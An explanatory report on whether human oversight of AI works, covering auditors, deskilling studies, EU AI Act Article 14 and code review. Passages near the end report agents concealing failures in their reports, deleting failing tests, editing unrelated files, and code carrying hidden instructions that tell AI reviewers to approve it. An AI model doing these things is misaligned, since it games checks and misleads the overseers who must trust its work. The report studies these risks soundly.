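The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) warns that results covering a whole population may be less conclusive about any single item than traditional testing. Matching an invoice to an order and a payment shows that the company's records agree, but not that the goods arrived. A junior auditor can check that by calling the customer.

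### When auditors discount the machine

An exception is useful only if the auditor takes it seriously. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla, 2022) tested this in an experiment on complex estimates, which are figures that a company has to judge rather than count. Auditors received the same evidence contradicting a client's estimate, but some learned that it came from a human specialist at their firm and others that it came from the firm's AI system.

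Auditors who thought the evidence came from AI proposed smaller corrections to the client's figure. The gap was widest when the client had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

Some of this caution may be reasonable, because an auditor can ask a specialist to explain a number and defend it to the client. But these auditors were working with an earlier generation of AI, before most of them would have used a chatbot at work, and later auditors may trust AI more. In Goulas and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Greek teachers were less willing to correct a harsh mark when they thought an AI had given it. Whether people trust AI too much or too little seems to depend on the task, and perhaps on who else is involved, since an auditor who ignores an AI's warning avoids an argument with a paying client.

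US regulators have mostly worried that auditors will trust AI too much. According to the law firm King & Spalding, George Botic warned while acting chair of the PCAOB that AI may erode scepticism if it influences auditors' judgement without strong governance. But a firm that trains its staff only to doubt the software could worsen the opposite problem, too little trust.

### How much a person still has to read

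The FRC's guidance gives two hypothetical examples in which people have very different roles. In one, a language model summarises the minutes of a company's board meetings and flags passages that may matter. The auditor must still read the minutes, and look more closely wherever the summary is surprising or affects the assessment of risk, so the tool saves little reading. It might catch something the auditor would have missed, but reading the summary first may also make it harder for the auditor to notice anything the tool left out.

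The other example concerns sales contracts, and here the AI decides which ones a person will examine:

1. The software splits each contract into numbered passages.
2. A language model picks out the passages that could signal a problem, such as refund terms or bonus payments.
3. The model judges how much risk the less clear-cut passages carry.
4. A calculator combines the results into a score for each contract.
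5. The auditor tests every contract that scores above a set threshold.

The model can flag uncertain cases for a person to review. Otherwise nobody reviews individual contract scores, and the auditor considers only whether the overall result fits what the team knows about the company. If the model wrongly gives a risky contract a low score, a person may never open it.

Under ordinary sampling, auditors don't open most of the contracts either. The FRC argues that a firm can reasonably accept more mistakes from a tool if the risk of approving wrong accounts is still lower than with the alternatives. The argument is sound as long as the firm knows how often the tool goes wrong. In the contract example, the firm learns this almost entirely from tests before the tool's release, because the auditors who use it see few of its misses.

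### Did AI make audits better?

Firms could learn more about their tools by tracking what happens after release. For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the FRC asked the six largest UK firms how they approve and monitor automated tools, some of which use AI. All six tested tools before use, but afterwards they mostly counted how many teams used the popular ones, typically to work out how many software licences they needed. No firm formally measured the effect on audit quality, and only one reported usage against targets.

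The firms also admitted that their approval processes might not cover the extra risks of AI, and were planning changes. They answered in spring 2024, so practice may have improved since. The FRC plans another review, this time of how the largest firms control and monitor generative AI.

Outside researchers have tried to study AI's effect on audits using data on who works at audit firms. Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022), in *Is artificial intelligence improving the audit process?*, used CVs to estimate what share of each firm's staff worked on AI, then looked at restatements, in which a company corrects accounts that its auditor had already approved. Law and Shen (2024), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?*, identified AI staff in the same way but compared local offices instead of whole firms. They followed each office before and after it hired its first AI employee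 and compared it with offices that had none.

| | Fedyk and colleagues | Law and Shen |
|---|---|---|
| CVs | More than 310,000, from 36 US firms | More than 407,000, from 648 US offices of 163 firms |
| Years | 2010–2019 | 2011–2019 |
| Audit quality | Restatements 5.0 percentage points less likely | More accurate warnings about failing companies and weak financial controls |
| Number of auditors | 3.6% lower after three years, 7.1% after four | 4.3% higher |
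| Junior auditors | 5.7% lower after three years, 11.8% after four | Higher |

Fedyk and colleagues' figures show what followed when a firm's share of AI staff rose by one standard deviation more over three years, a typical-sized difference in their data. The shares were tiny, growing from 0.08 percent of all staff in 2010 to 0.37 percent in 2019.

Both studies found better audits where there were more AI staff. Fedyk and colleagues also ruled out some other explanations, since restatements didn't fall when a firm had stronger general data-analysis skills or when the client rather than the auditor invested in AI. The link between AI staff and better audits was stronger in 2014–2017 than in 2010–2013, as it should be if the tools were improving.

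This result is only a correlation. The four largest firms carried out about 80 percent of the audits that Fedyk and colleagues studied, so a large part of the result depends on differences between four companies that were changing in many other ways. Restatements also happen only when somebody notices the error. The likelihood of a restatement serious enough to count as material fell by much less, 1.4 percentage points.

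The studies disagree about AI's effect on audit jobs. Law and Shen point out that slower growth in the number of auditors isn't the same as a fall, and the workforce in Fedyk and colleagues' data roughly doubled over the decade. When Law and Shen reran the earlier analysis, the evidence for job losses looked weaker, because the result depended on how they controlled for firm size. A weakness of their own method is that offices that hire AI specialists may already be growing, although Law and Shen tried to correct for this using the local supply of AI talent.

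All 17 partners whom Fedyk and colleagues interviewed agreed that AI was removing lower-level tasks, while none of the 11 whom Law and Shen interviewed thought it had replaced auditors or would do so. Both can be true if juniors move on to other work, though whether that work teaches them as much is a separate question. Neither study covers generative AI, which can draft the working papers that juniors used to write.

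### A sudden improvement in US inspections

The PCAOB published the results of its latest inspections of the largest firms in August 2026. It counts an audit as seriously deficient if the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it, even if the accounts were right. Across the "Big Four" (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency fell from 20 percent in the 2024 inspections to 8 percent in 2025. At EY it fell from 28 percent to 5 percent.

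*AI: Building Better Independent Auditors?* (2026) quotes EY as calling its result the "direct result" of a $1 billion investment in technology and talent, including wider use of AI. EY also credited training and shifting staff time towards difficult judgements, so even EY presents AI as only part of the explanation.

George Kramer, a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, doubts that better auditing explains the whole fall. In the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), Kramer calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17 percent. Over the same period, the US government replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The four reports' dates span nine weeks, whereas the previous year's reports all had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings, but admits that this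 is speculation about a confidential process.

British inspections offer a rough comparison, since many of the UK firms' tools come from their global networks. The FRC judged that 83 percent of the audits it inspected at the six largest firms in 2025–26 needed no more than limited improvements, down slightly from 86 percent the year before. If new AI tools had greatly improved auditing worldwide, these results might have shown it. But the Big Four already scored 89 percent or more in both years, which left them less room to improve, and the two regulators grade audits differently.

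The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, sees real progress in the US figures. People outside the firms can't tell how much of that progress is due to AI, because they don't know which of the inspected audits used it or for what.

### A consulting report with invented references

The best-known AI failure at a Big Four firm happened in consulting, not auditing. Deloitte charged the Australian government about A$440,000 for a report on a computer system that helps to penalise welfare recipients who break the conditions of their payments. After the government published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited nonexistent works. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed that the team had used a generative AI model, and refunded part of the fee. The government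 department said the recommendations still stood.

The case is evidence of poor internal review in consulting, but it doesn't show how often auditors make similar mistakes. No audit regulator routinely inspects consulting reports, and the rules that require a second partner on a listed company's audit don't apply to them. The firm's own reviewers and the client were the main safeguards, and both let the references through. As with the newspapers' summer reading list, looking up a few titles would probably have revealed the problem.

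## Do reviewers lose the expertise that checking requires?

Some reviewers may lose this expertise, but hardly anyone has tested reviewers over time, and the best studies of other workers disagree. Expertise can be lost in several ways. Experienced people can get worse at work they no longer do. Newcomers can fail to learn it. For example, a junior auditor who never matched invoices by hand may become a manager who can't tell when the software has matched them wrongly. A whole team can also lose track of how its system works, even if every member is as skilled as before.

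### Knowledge that comes from practice

Some of a good reviewer's knowledge is tacit, meaning that nobody can fully write it down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". He noted that people can recognise a face among thousands but usually can't say how. Similarly, a programmer who has repaired a dozen payment systems may feel uneasy about a change to the shop app's postage code before finding anything wrong with it. A newcomer can't get that feeling from a list of common faults.

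Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, explains why automation puts such knowledge at risk. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which tends to be the hardest part. An operator in an automated plant mostly watches, but has to take over when something unusual goes wrong. Taking over requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day, yet the operator no longer practises by running it day to day, and has fewer chances to practise the more reliable the machine is.

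Bainbridge also suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of operators who had learned to run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Most senior code reviewers today likewise learned to program before AI could do it for them, so current reviewers could do well on tests for years before any shortage of skilled reviewers appeared. But reviewers usually have more time than plant operators, who may have only minutes to act.

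### Do experts get worse?

The best-known evidence of fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, with the AI on for some dates and off for others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent after (145 of 648).

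A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance, and it remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. But the clinics also became busier over the same period. Poland suspended its national screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggested that the heavier workload might explain the fall. Osmani also doubted that doctors with 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits.

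Another reason for this caution is that when the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the rate before it arrived. That difference could be chance, but if it isn't, either the doctors had got so much worse that the AI couldn't make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods.

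A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so its rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. Mori is also an author of the Polish study.

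| Share of patients in whom doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish doctors, all experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian doctors, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian doctors, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group's odds of finding a polyp changed significantly between the first phase and the last. For the experienced doctors, the odds after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it, with an uncertainty range of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate was 0.69, so the Norwegian trial would probably have detected a decline of that size. The trial is less informative about the inexperienced doctors because several of them did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

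Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors still used AI on some days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. If the Polish decline was real, it may have been a lapse in vigilance that goes away once people stop expecting help. That possibility is only slightly reassuring for code review, where reviewers keep using AI and still have to notice what it misses.

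Even a real decline in one skill might not make doctors worse overall. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may spend less effort watching for growths and more on examining the whole bowel or deciding what to do next. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if nobody preserves the abilities that doctors need when the AI fails. Budzyń and colleagues replied that their study was meant only to generate hypotheses.

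Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in diagnosis, classifies the Polish result as a "signal", meaning that it comes from a single study or from a design that leaves other explanations possible. Clinicians are more worried than this evidence justifies. In a survey of US health-care workers reported by Scientific American, 77 percent of physicians and 70 percent of nurses feared losing skills by relying too much on AI.

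### What people learn when AI does the work

The evidence about learners is stronger because it includes a randomised experiment, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

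The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a gap of about 15 percentage points. A summary from Anthropic, where both researchers worked, gives averages of 50 percent with AI and 67 percent without, a slightly larger gap. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code fails), which is close to what a reviewer does. People without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them to debug.

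The researchers watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
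| Left all the coding to it | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 percent, as good as the group without AI, while the 12 in the bottom three averaged about 33 percent. Asking questions may well protect learning, but these results don't establish that. The groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant, so those who asked good questions may have been better programmers to begin with.

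More than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, so the experiment is better evidence about experienced people learning a new tool than about beginners learning to program. It tested their knowledge minutes later and did not measure what they retained over months. Nobody in the experiment reviewed another person's code. The assistant was a chatbot running on GPT-4o, now an old model. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with agents, because users need to ask them fewer questions and so have less occasion to think.

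Other studies also suggest that how people use AI matters more than whether they use it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles, linked AI help that replaced people's own reasoning to weaker short-term learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming contests, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of reliance on AI improved more slowly. This pattern did not appear among users linked to the teams at two elite contests. Those contests forbid AI, so they may select people who use it to practise more rather than to avoid practising.

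Medical educators call the worst outcome "never-skilling", in which trainees who rely on AI from the start never develop the skill. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cautions that current evidence doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, partly because measuring how people use existing skills is much easier than measuring whether they are forming new ones.

Learners also pick up skills from the people who check their work. This kind of learning may be declining too, since 62 percent of the reviewers Newman and colleagues asked said their exchanges with authors felt less like mentoring. If audit firms hire fewer juniors, as one of the two studies of AI staff suggested, there will also be fewer people to teach.

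### When nobody can explain the system

Even excellent programmers can be unable to review their team's code well if nobody remembers why it works as it does. The software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey calls this loss of understanding "cognitive debt", by analogy with "technical debt", which means shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder. Cognitive debt is in people's heads, so a team can build it up even if the code is tidy.

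Storey (2026) takes the idea from the computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued that a program is both its code and a theory, shared among its developers, of what the code does, why they built it that way and how to change it safely. Storey saw one team lose its shared theory in a course where students built software products. By the seventh or eighth week, the team couldn't make even simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code, but none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts fitted together.

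That story is about one team of students under deadline pressure, and such teams lost track of how their own code worked long before AI. In a follow-up post, Storey describes programmers who say the same thing has happened to them with AI, and others who reply that the problem is bad engineering, which clear specifications, tests and careful review would prevent. Storey agrees in principle. But when new code takes almost no effort to produce with AI, even a disciplined team may have to slow down deliberately to keep understanding what it has built.

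*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that few studies measure how well people understand particular pieces of software. Understanding can be measured indirectly by using project records to see how much of a component is one person's work, which is called code ownership. In a 2011 study of Windows Vista and Windows 7, Christian Bird and colleagues found more failures in components that many people had each changed only a little. Presumably someone who knows a component well makes fewer mistakes in it and notices more of other people's mistakes.

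AI makes this measure harder to trust. If a developer has an agent write most of a component, the records may name that developer as its main author, even if they never read it. When nobody else reviews a change, which became more common at the company He and colleagues studied, its author may be the only person who knew what changed. But the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed were split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up with the whole system, so it isn't clear that teams have lost their shared knowledge.

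### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, turn these worries into a general argument against relying on human oversight as companies now practise it. They claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who supervises an AI agent does less of the work, so their skill and grasp of the situation fade. The agent also produces more plans, actions and explanations than the supervisor can follow, and asks for permission so often that the supervisor gets used to saying yes. This leaves the supervisor poorly prepared to notice when the agent makes a serious mistake.

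The argument also includes a feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using people's reactions, including whether users approve of what the system did. If overseers approve carelessly, training may reward whatever behavior gets their approval.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can describe a risky plan frankly, mentioning a doubtful step, or smoothly, leaving it out. An attentive reviewer approves 70 percent of the frank plans but only 40 percent of the smooth ones, because they investigate and find the omission. A tired reviewer approves 60 percent of the frank plans, where the doubt is in plain sight, and 95 percent of the smooth ones. Training on the attentive reviewer's approvals would make the agent franker, while training on the tired reviewer's would make it leave out doubtful steps, which would make the next reviewer's job even harder. This could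 happen without anyone intending it.

The steps of the argument have very different support.

| Step | Evidence from people reviewing AI's work | Evidence carried over from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers take shortcuts | Experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do | Experiments on automation bias |
| They look less closely over time | Yu and colleagues' reviewers approved more and commented less, though the code may have improved | The Polish colonoscopy study, which the Norwegian trial did not confirm |
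| They lose skill, or never gain it | None | Shen and Tamkin's experiment with learners |
| Training on their approvals makes AI harder to oversee | None | Users prefer and trust chatbots that agree with them too readily |

Mitchell and colleagues themselves call the loop "potential". It also depends on how developers train their systems. When the reward comes from automatic tests or another AI's judgement, a tired human's approval and a careful human's objection both have less influence.

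The slogan also conflates lapses in attention with a lack of skill. These need different evidence, because rest can restore attention but can't give someone a skill they never learned. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns attention, effort or trust. For example, they cite a study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which ChatGPT users showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, these users also stayed less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 of the 54 participants took part in that session. Weaker connectivity while writing an essay doesn't show that someone would fail to spot a bug.

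Mitchell and colleagues answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, while an agent acts and asks for permission along the way, and that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. This is a good reason not to count on adaptation, but it doesn't show that adaptation will fail. Some reviewers seem to have become more careful, including those who told Rahman and colleagues that they now run AI-written code themselves.

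The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* makes much the same argument and has no new data, but it includes a useful example. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI may no longer notice when an important clause is missing, because that judgement used to come from drafting hundreds of contracts. The concern is reasonable, and researchers could test it by giving such lawyers contracts with clauses deliberately left out.

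### Which lost skills can reviewers do without?

Teams can make up for some of the loss by writing more down, and they have a new reason to do so because AI agents need the same background as a new colleague. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) describes a program's recorded goals and reasons as necessary for both people and AI to work on it effectively. For example, a note that the postage code rounds up because of a customs rule could keep an agent from "fixing" the rounding and help a reviewer see why that change is wrong. Before AI, companies often lost such knowledge when the person who had it left.

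If Polanyi was right, notes can't hold everything an expert knows. Storey argues that even perfect documentation wouldn't build understanding by itself, because people need help finding the right parts and connecting them. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a tool for this, in which developers create guided walks through their code. AI suggests places to stop and flags explanations that may be out of date. People choose what matters and write the explanations, because that effort is how they come to understand the code. Storey demonstrates the tool with a tour of its own code, but this doesn't show whether it helps a team review better.

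AI can also teach. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) cites a trial in which students learned more in less time from an AI tutor than in a well-taught class. The tutor made them work through the reasoning instead of giving them the answer. They took the test right after the lessons, so it isn't clear how much they could do later without the tutor. AI help that isn't designed to teach may not teach much. The inexperienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps while the AI was on. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last, but they found no significant improvement after they removed the AI.

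Finally, some skills may not be worth keeping. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz partly because remembering the exact form of a command matters less when an AI can supply it. Similarly, if AI reviewers come to catch nearly every rounding error, few more will get through when people stop noticing them. But the largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's experiment was in debugging, a skill people need to understand why an AI's code has failed.

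Which knowledge reviewers can safely forget therefore depends on what AI still misses. In Yang, He and colleagues' benchmark, AI reviewers did worse on private code that required more knowledge of the whole system to review. If that weakness lasts, a team's knowledge of its own system is the expertise it most needs to keep. So far, researchers have also measured this kind of expertise the least.

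## What do oversight rules assume about human reviewers, and are they right?

Most rules that require human oversight of AI specify who must approve its work or be able to stop it. They rarely require evidence that this person would notice a mistake. The European Union's AI Act goes further by describing what an overseer must be able to do, but it sets no standard for how many mistakes the overseer should catch.

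### What the EU's AI Act requires

The Act's oversight rules, in Article 14, cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and mainly bind the company that makes the system. The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use.

Suppose a supermarket chain buys software that ranks applicants and has a recruiter oversee it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the software's maker must enable the recruiter to:

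- understand what the software can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the rankings correctly
- ignore or reverse any ranking
- stop the software safely

People who know about automation bias can still fall for it. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight simulator study, a warning made people less likely to follow an automated aid's wrong instructions but no better at noticing what the aid had missed. A warned recruiter might question an odd candidate at the top of an AI-ranked list but still never look for good candidates at the bottom.

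Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine what the clause means legally. One difficulty is proving bias. An inspector can see that the recruiter accepted the software's top 20 candidates, but can't tell bias from agreement if nobody knows which applicants were the best. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) likewise warns that traditional compliance tests can't easily cover such requirements. A checklist can confirm that the recruiter took a training course, but finding out whether the recruiter catches bad rankings would take an experiment with rankings the inspector knows to be wrong. Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific rules.

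Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance. If a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a list of banned fans, for example, the stadium can't act on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule is there because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person, according to the Act's introductory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

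If each checker would wrongly confirm 20 percent of false matches, and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). But requiring both to confirm a match also loses more true matches. If each wrongly rejects 10 percent of true matches, at least one of them will reject 19 percent (1 − 0.9²). The checkers' errors may also not be independent, especially if both first see that the software is "97 percent confident".

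EU or national law can waive the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider the rule disproportionate. In these settings, a wrong match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

None of Article 14 applies yet, so nobody can say how well it works in practice. Its rules were due to take effect for most high-risk uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that delays in technical standards and national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists the start date as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

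### Prompts, code review and outside auditors

AI agents often ask their user's permission before they run a command or change a file. Some organisations require this. The UK's environment department, Defra, tells its developers to keep a human approval step between a model and anything that runs a command, writes to a database or merges code.

Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent's user wants the job finished but also has to check it. Suppose an agent asks to delete a folder of temporary files. To judge the request, the user has to know what is in the folder, what the agent has already done and what it plans to do next. The agent's account of this may be wrong, since agents sometimes write reports that conceal their failures.

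Harmful requests are also likely to be rare. If an agent asks for permission 100 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about once every 100 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. Many developers let their agents proceed without asking at all, according to the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes advice on software security.

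AI companies also rely on people to review the code their models write, including code for building the next models. Anthropic says a person still approves the output of work that Claude "leads." But Newman and colleagues list OpenAI among the companies that have built systems for developing software with little or no human involvement.

In the newest scheme, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 "to monitor model safety", according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The agreement sets dates for an accord that the companies signed with the White House in September. By the same day, each company must also form an internal safety team and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways".

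*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for the new controls in place, so a company could hire its auditor a month before it has any such standards to audit against. Financial auditors, by contrast, can compare a company's accounts with detailed accounting rules.

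### What the schemes take on trust

Anyone who relies on a human approval assumes that the person looked at the work, looked carefully, felt accountable, judged independently and knew enough. Oversight schemes depend on these assumptions to different degrees, and they mostly check paperwork.

| Scheme | What it assumes about people | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14, one overseer | They look carefully, know enough and feel responsible for stepping in | The system gives them suitable information and controls |
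| Article 14(5), two people | The same, and they judge independently | Two qualified people each confirmed the match |
| Approval prompts | They read each request and understand its effects | Somebody clicked "approve" |
| Code review at AI companies | All five | Somebody recorded an approval, where the company requires one |
| The accord's auditors | They know enough and are independent of the company | The company hired an auditor |

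None of these checks measures how many mistakes the person catches. Technical standards for Article 14 could still require such a measurement, and the accord's auditors could choose to measure this at the companies they examine.

Accountability differs by scheme. Someone who lets an agent delete their own files bears the loss, so they have a good reason to read the prompt. They have less reason to read it if the agent is about to damage somebody else's system. The accord's auditors will work for the companies they judge. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, but regulators inspect their work and can punish them.

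### Can human oversight make a bad system acceptable?

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that untested oversight may do harm as well as fail to help. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably do what the policies require of them. Such policies can still legitimise a flawed system, because an agency can answer any criticism by saying that a person makes the final decision. That person can then become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame when the system causes harm.

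Whether Green is right about a particular system depends on what the agency would have done without the promise of human oversight, which is hard to establish. Suppose a benefits agency's software gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong, and caseworkers correct 40 of those errors, leaving 60. If the agency would have used the software anyway, imperfect oversight is better than none, because it prevented 40 errors. But if the agency would not have adopted the software without that promise, and caseworkers working without it would have made only 30 errors, the promise has led to 30 extra errors.

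Article 14 offers a partial answer, because it treats oversight as one safeguard among several. Oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy, so a company can't excuse inaccurate software merely by having a recruiter check its output. The article also places duties on the system's maker, who might otherwise leave everything to the overseer.

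Mitchell and colleagues accept much of Green's diagnosis but think better design can make oversight work. They want developers to build agents around what an overseer can realistically follow, and employers to protect overseers' attention and skills. Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit the plan to democratic review. The two positions are compatible, since good design should make Green's requirements easier to meet.

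### How the assumptions multiply

Oversight can be weak even if each assumption is mostly true, because a person has to get several things right to catch one fault. In its simplest form,

share of faults people catch = share of faulty changes they review × share of faults they find when they review

At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with a substantive review fell from about 39 percent to 21 percent. If reviewers find 60 percent of the faults in the pull requests they review, the share of all faults they catch fell from 23 percent (0.39 × 0.60) to 13 percent (0.21 × 0.60).

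The company also produced about 310 pull requests for every 100 it had produced before. If one in ten contained a fault, people would have caught 2.3 faults out of 10 at the start and 3.9 out of 31 at the end. The number getting past them would have risen from about 8 to 27, and automatic tests and AI reviewers would have had to catch those.

This calculation is only an illustration and could be too pessimistic. Faulty changes may attract more review than sound ones. If they were twice as likely as the average change to get a substantive review, people would still catch 25 percent of faults at the end. It also leaves out silent approvals, some of which may follow a careful reading. If every human review involved a careful reading, coverage would have fallen from 89 to 68 percent, and the share of faults caught from 53 to 41 percent. The true figure at the end could be anywhere from 13 to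 41 percent, and the records can't narrow that range.

The 60 percent figure can be the product of several higher rates. Suppose a reviewer reads carefully 80 percent of the time, recognises 85 percent of the faults in what they read carefully, and insists on a correction for 90 percent of those. Although each rate is fairly high, the reviewer stops only 61 percent of faults (0.80 × 0.85 × 0.90). Adding a second reviewer with the same rates would raise that to 85 percent, but only if the two reviewers' errors were independent.

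### Should people stop reviewing code?

If human review catches so little, companies could repair it or give it up. Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues for ending mandatory human review of routine changes. He estimates that developers at large organisations spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on reviews. When an AI writes the code, he expects the reviewer to approve it because it looks right and passes its tests, so the review slows the work without making it safer. Under his proposal, AI reviewers would approve most bug fixes and small features. People would still decide on high-risk changes, new designs and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

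Some companies go further and prohibit human review of code. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

Monperrus agrees with Mitchell and colleagues that human oversight is often hollow, but they draw opposite conclusions. The evidence that people rubber-stamp AI's code is too thin to support the argument. Monperrus supports the claim with a 2015 paper about Microsoft, written long before coding agents existed. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI-labelled pull requests drew slightly more human comments than other pull requests.

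The paper's case for AI reviewers also relies heavily on agents' success at fixing known problems, which is a different task from finding unknown ones. Yang, He and colleagues' benchmark tests whether agents can find unknown bugs, and the best agent missed 28 percent of them. Monperrus suggests requiring several AI reviewers to all agree before a change goes through, but this would help less than it seems to because different models often make the same mistakes. Monperrus also acknowledges that an attacker can hide instructions in code that tell an AI reviewer to approve it, and that nobody has fully solved this problem.

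OWASP's guidance calls for a developer to review, understand and approve every AI-generated change before it is merged. An AI's approval doesn't count. OWASP warns that agents sometimes delete a failing test instead of fixing the code. They also edit files unrelated to the task, and reviewers focused on the requested change miss those edits. The guidance calls missing them the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, but gives no figures. The claim also does little to support relying on human review, since it describes a failure by human reviewers.

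Debian, a volunteer project that produces a widely used operating system, voted on rules for AI-assisted contributions in August 2026. Under the winning text in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), contributors are expected to understand, review and test AI-assisted work before they submit it, but a second person doesn't have to review it. Newman and colleagues describe Debian as requiring human review for all pull requests, which is stricter than the resolution. Contributors are also encouraged, but not required, to disclose their use of AI. Voters preferred this option to a ban on AI-assisted contributions by 287 to 115. According to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, the vote left existing review practice unchanged.

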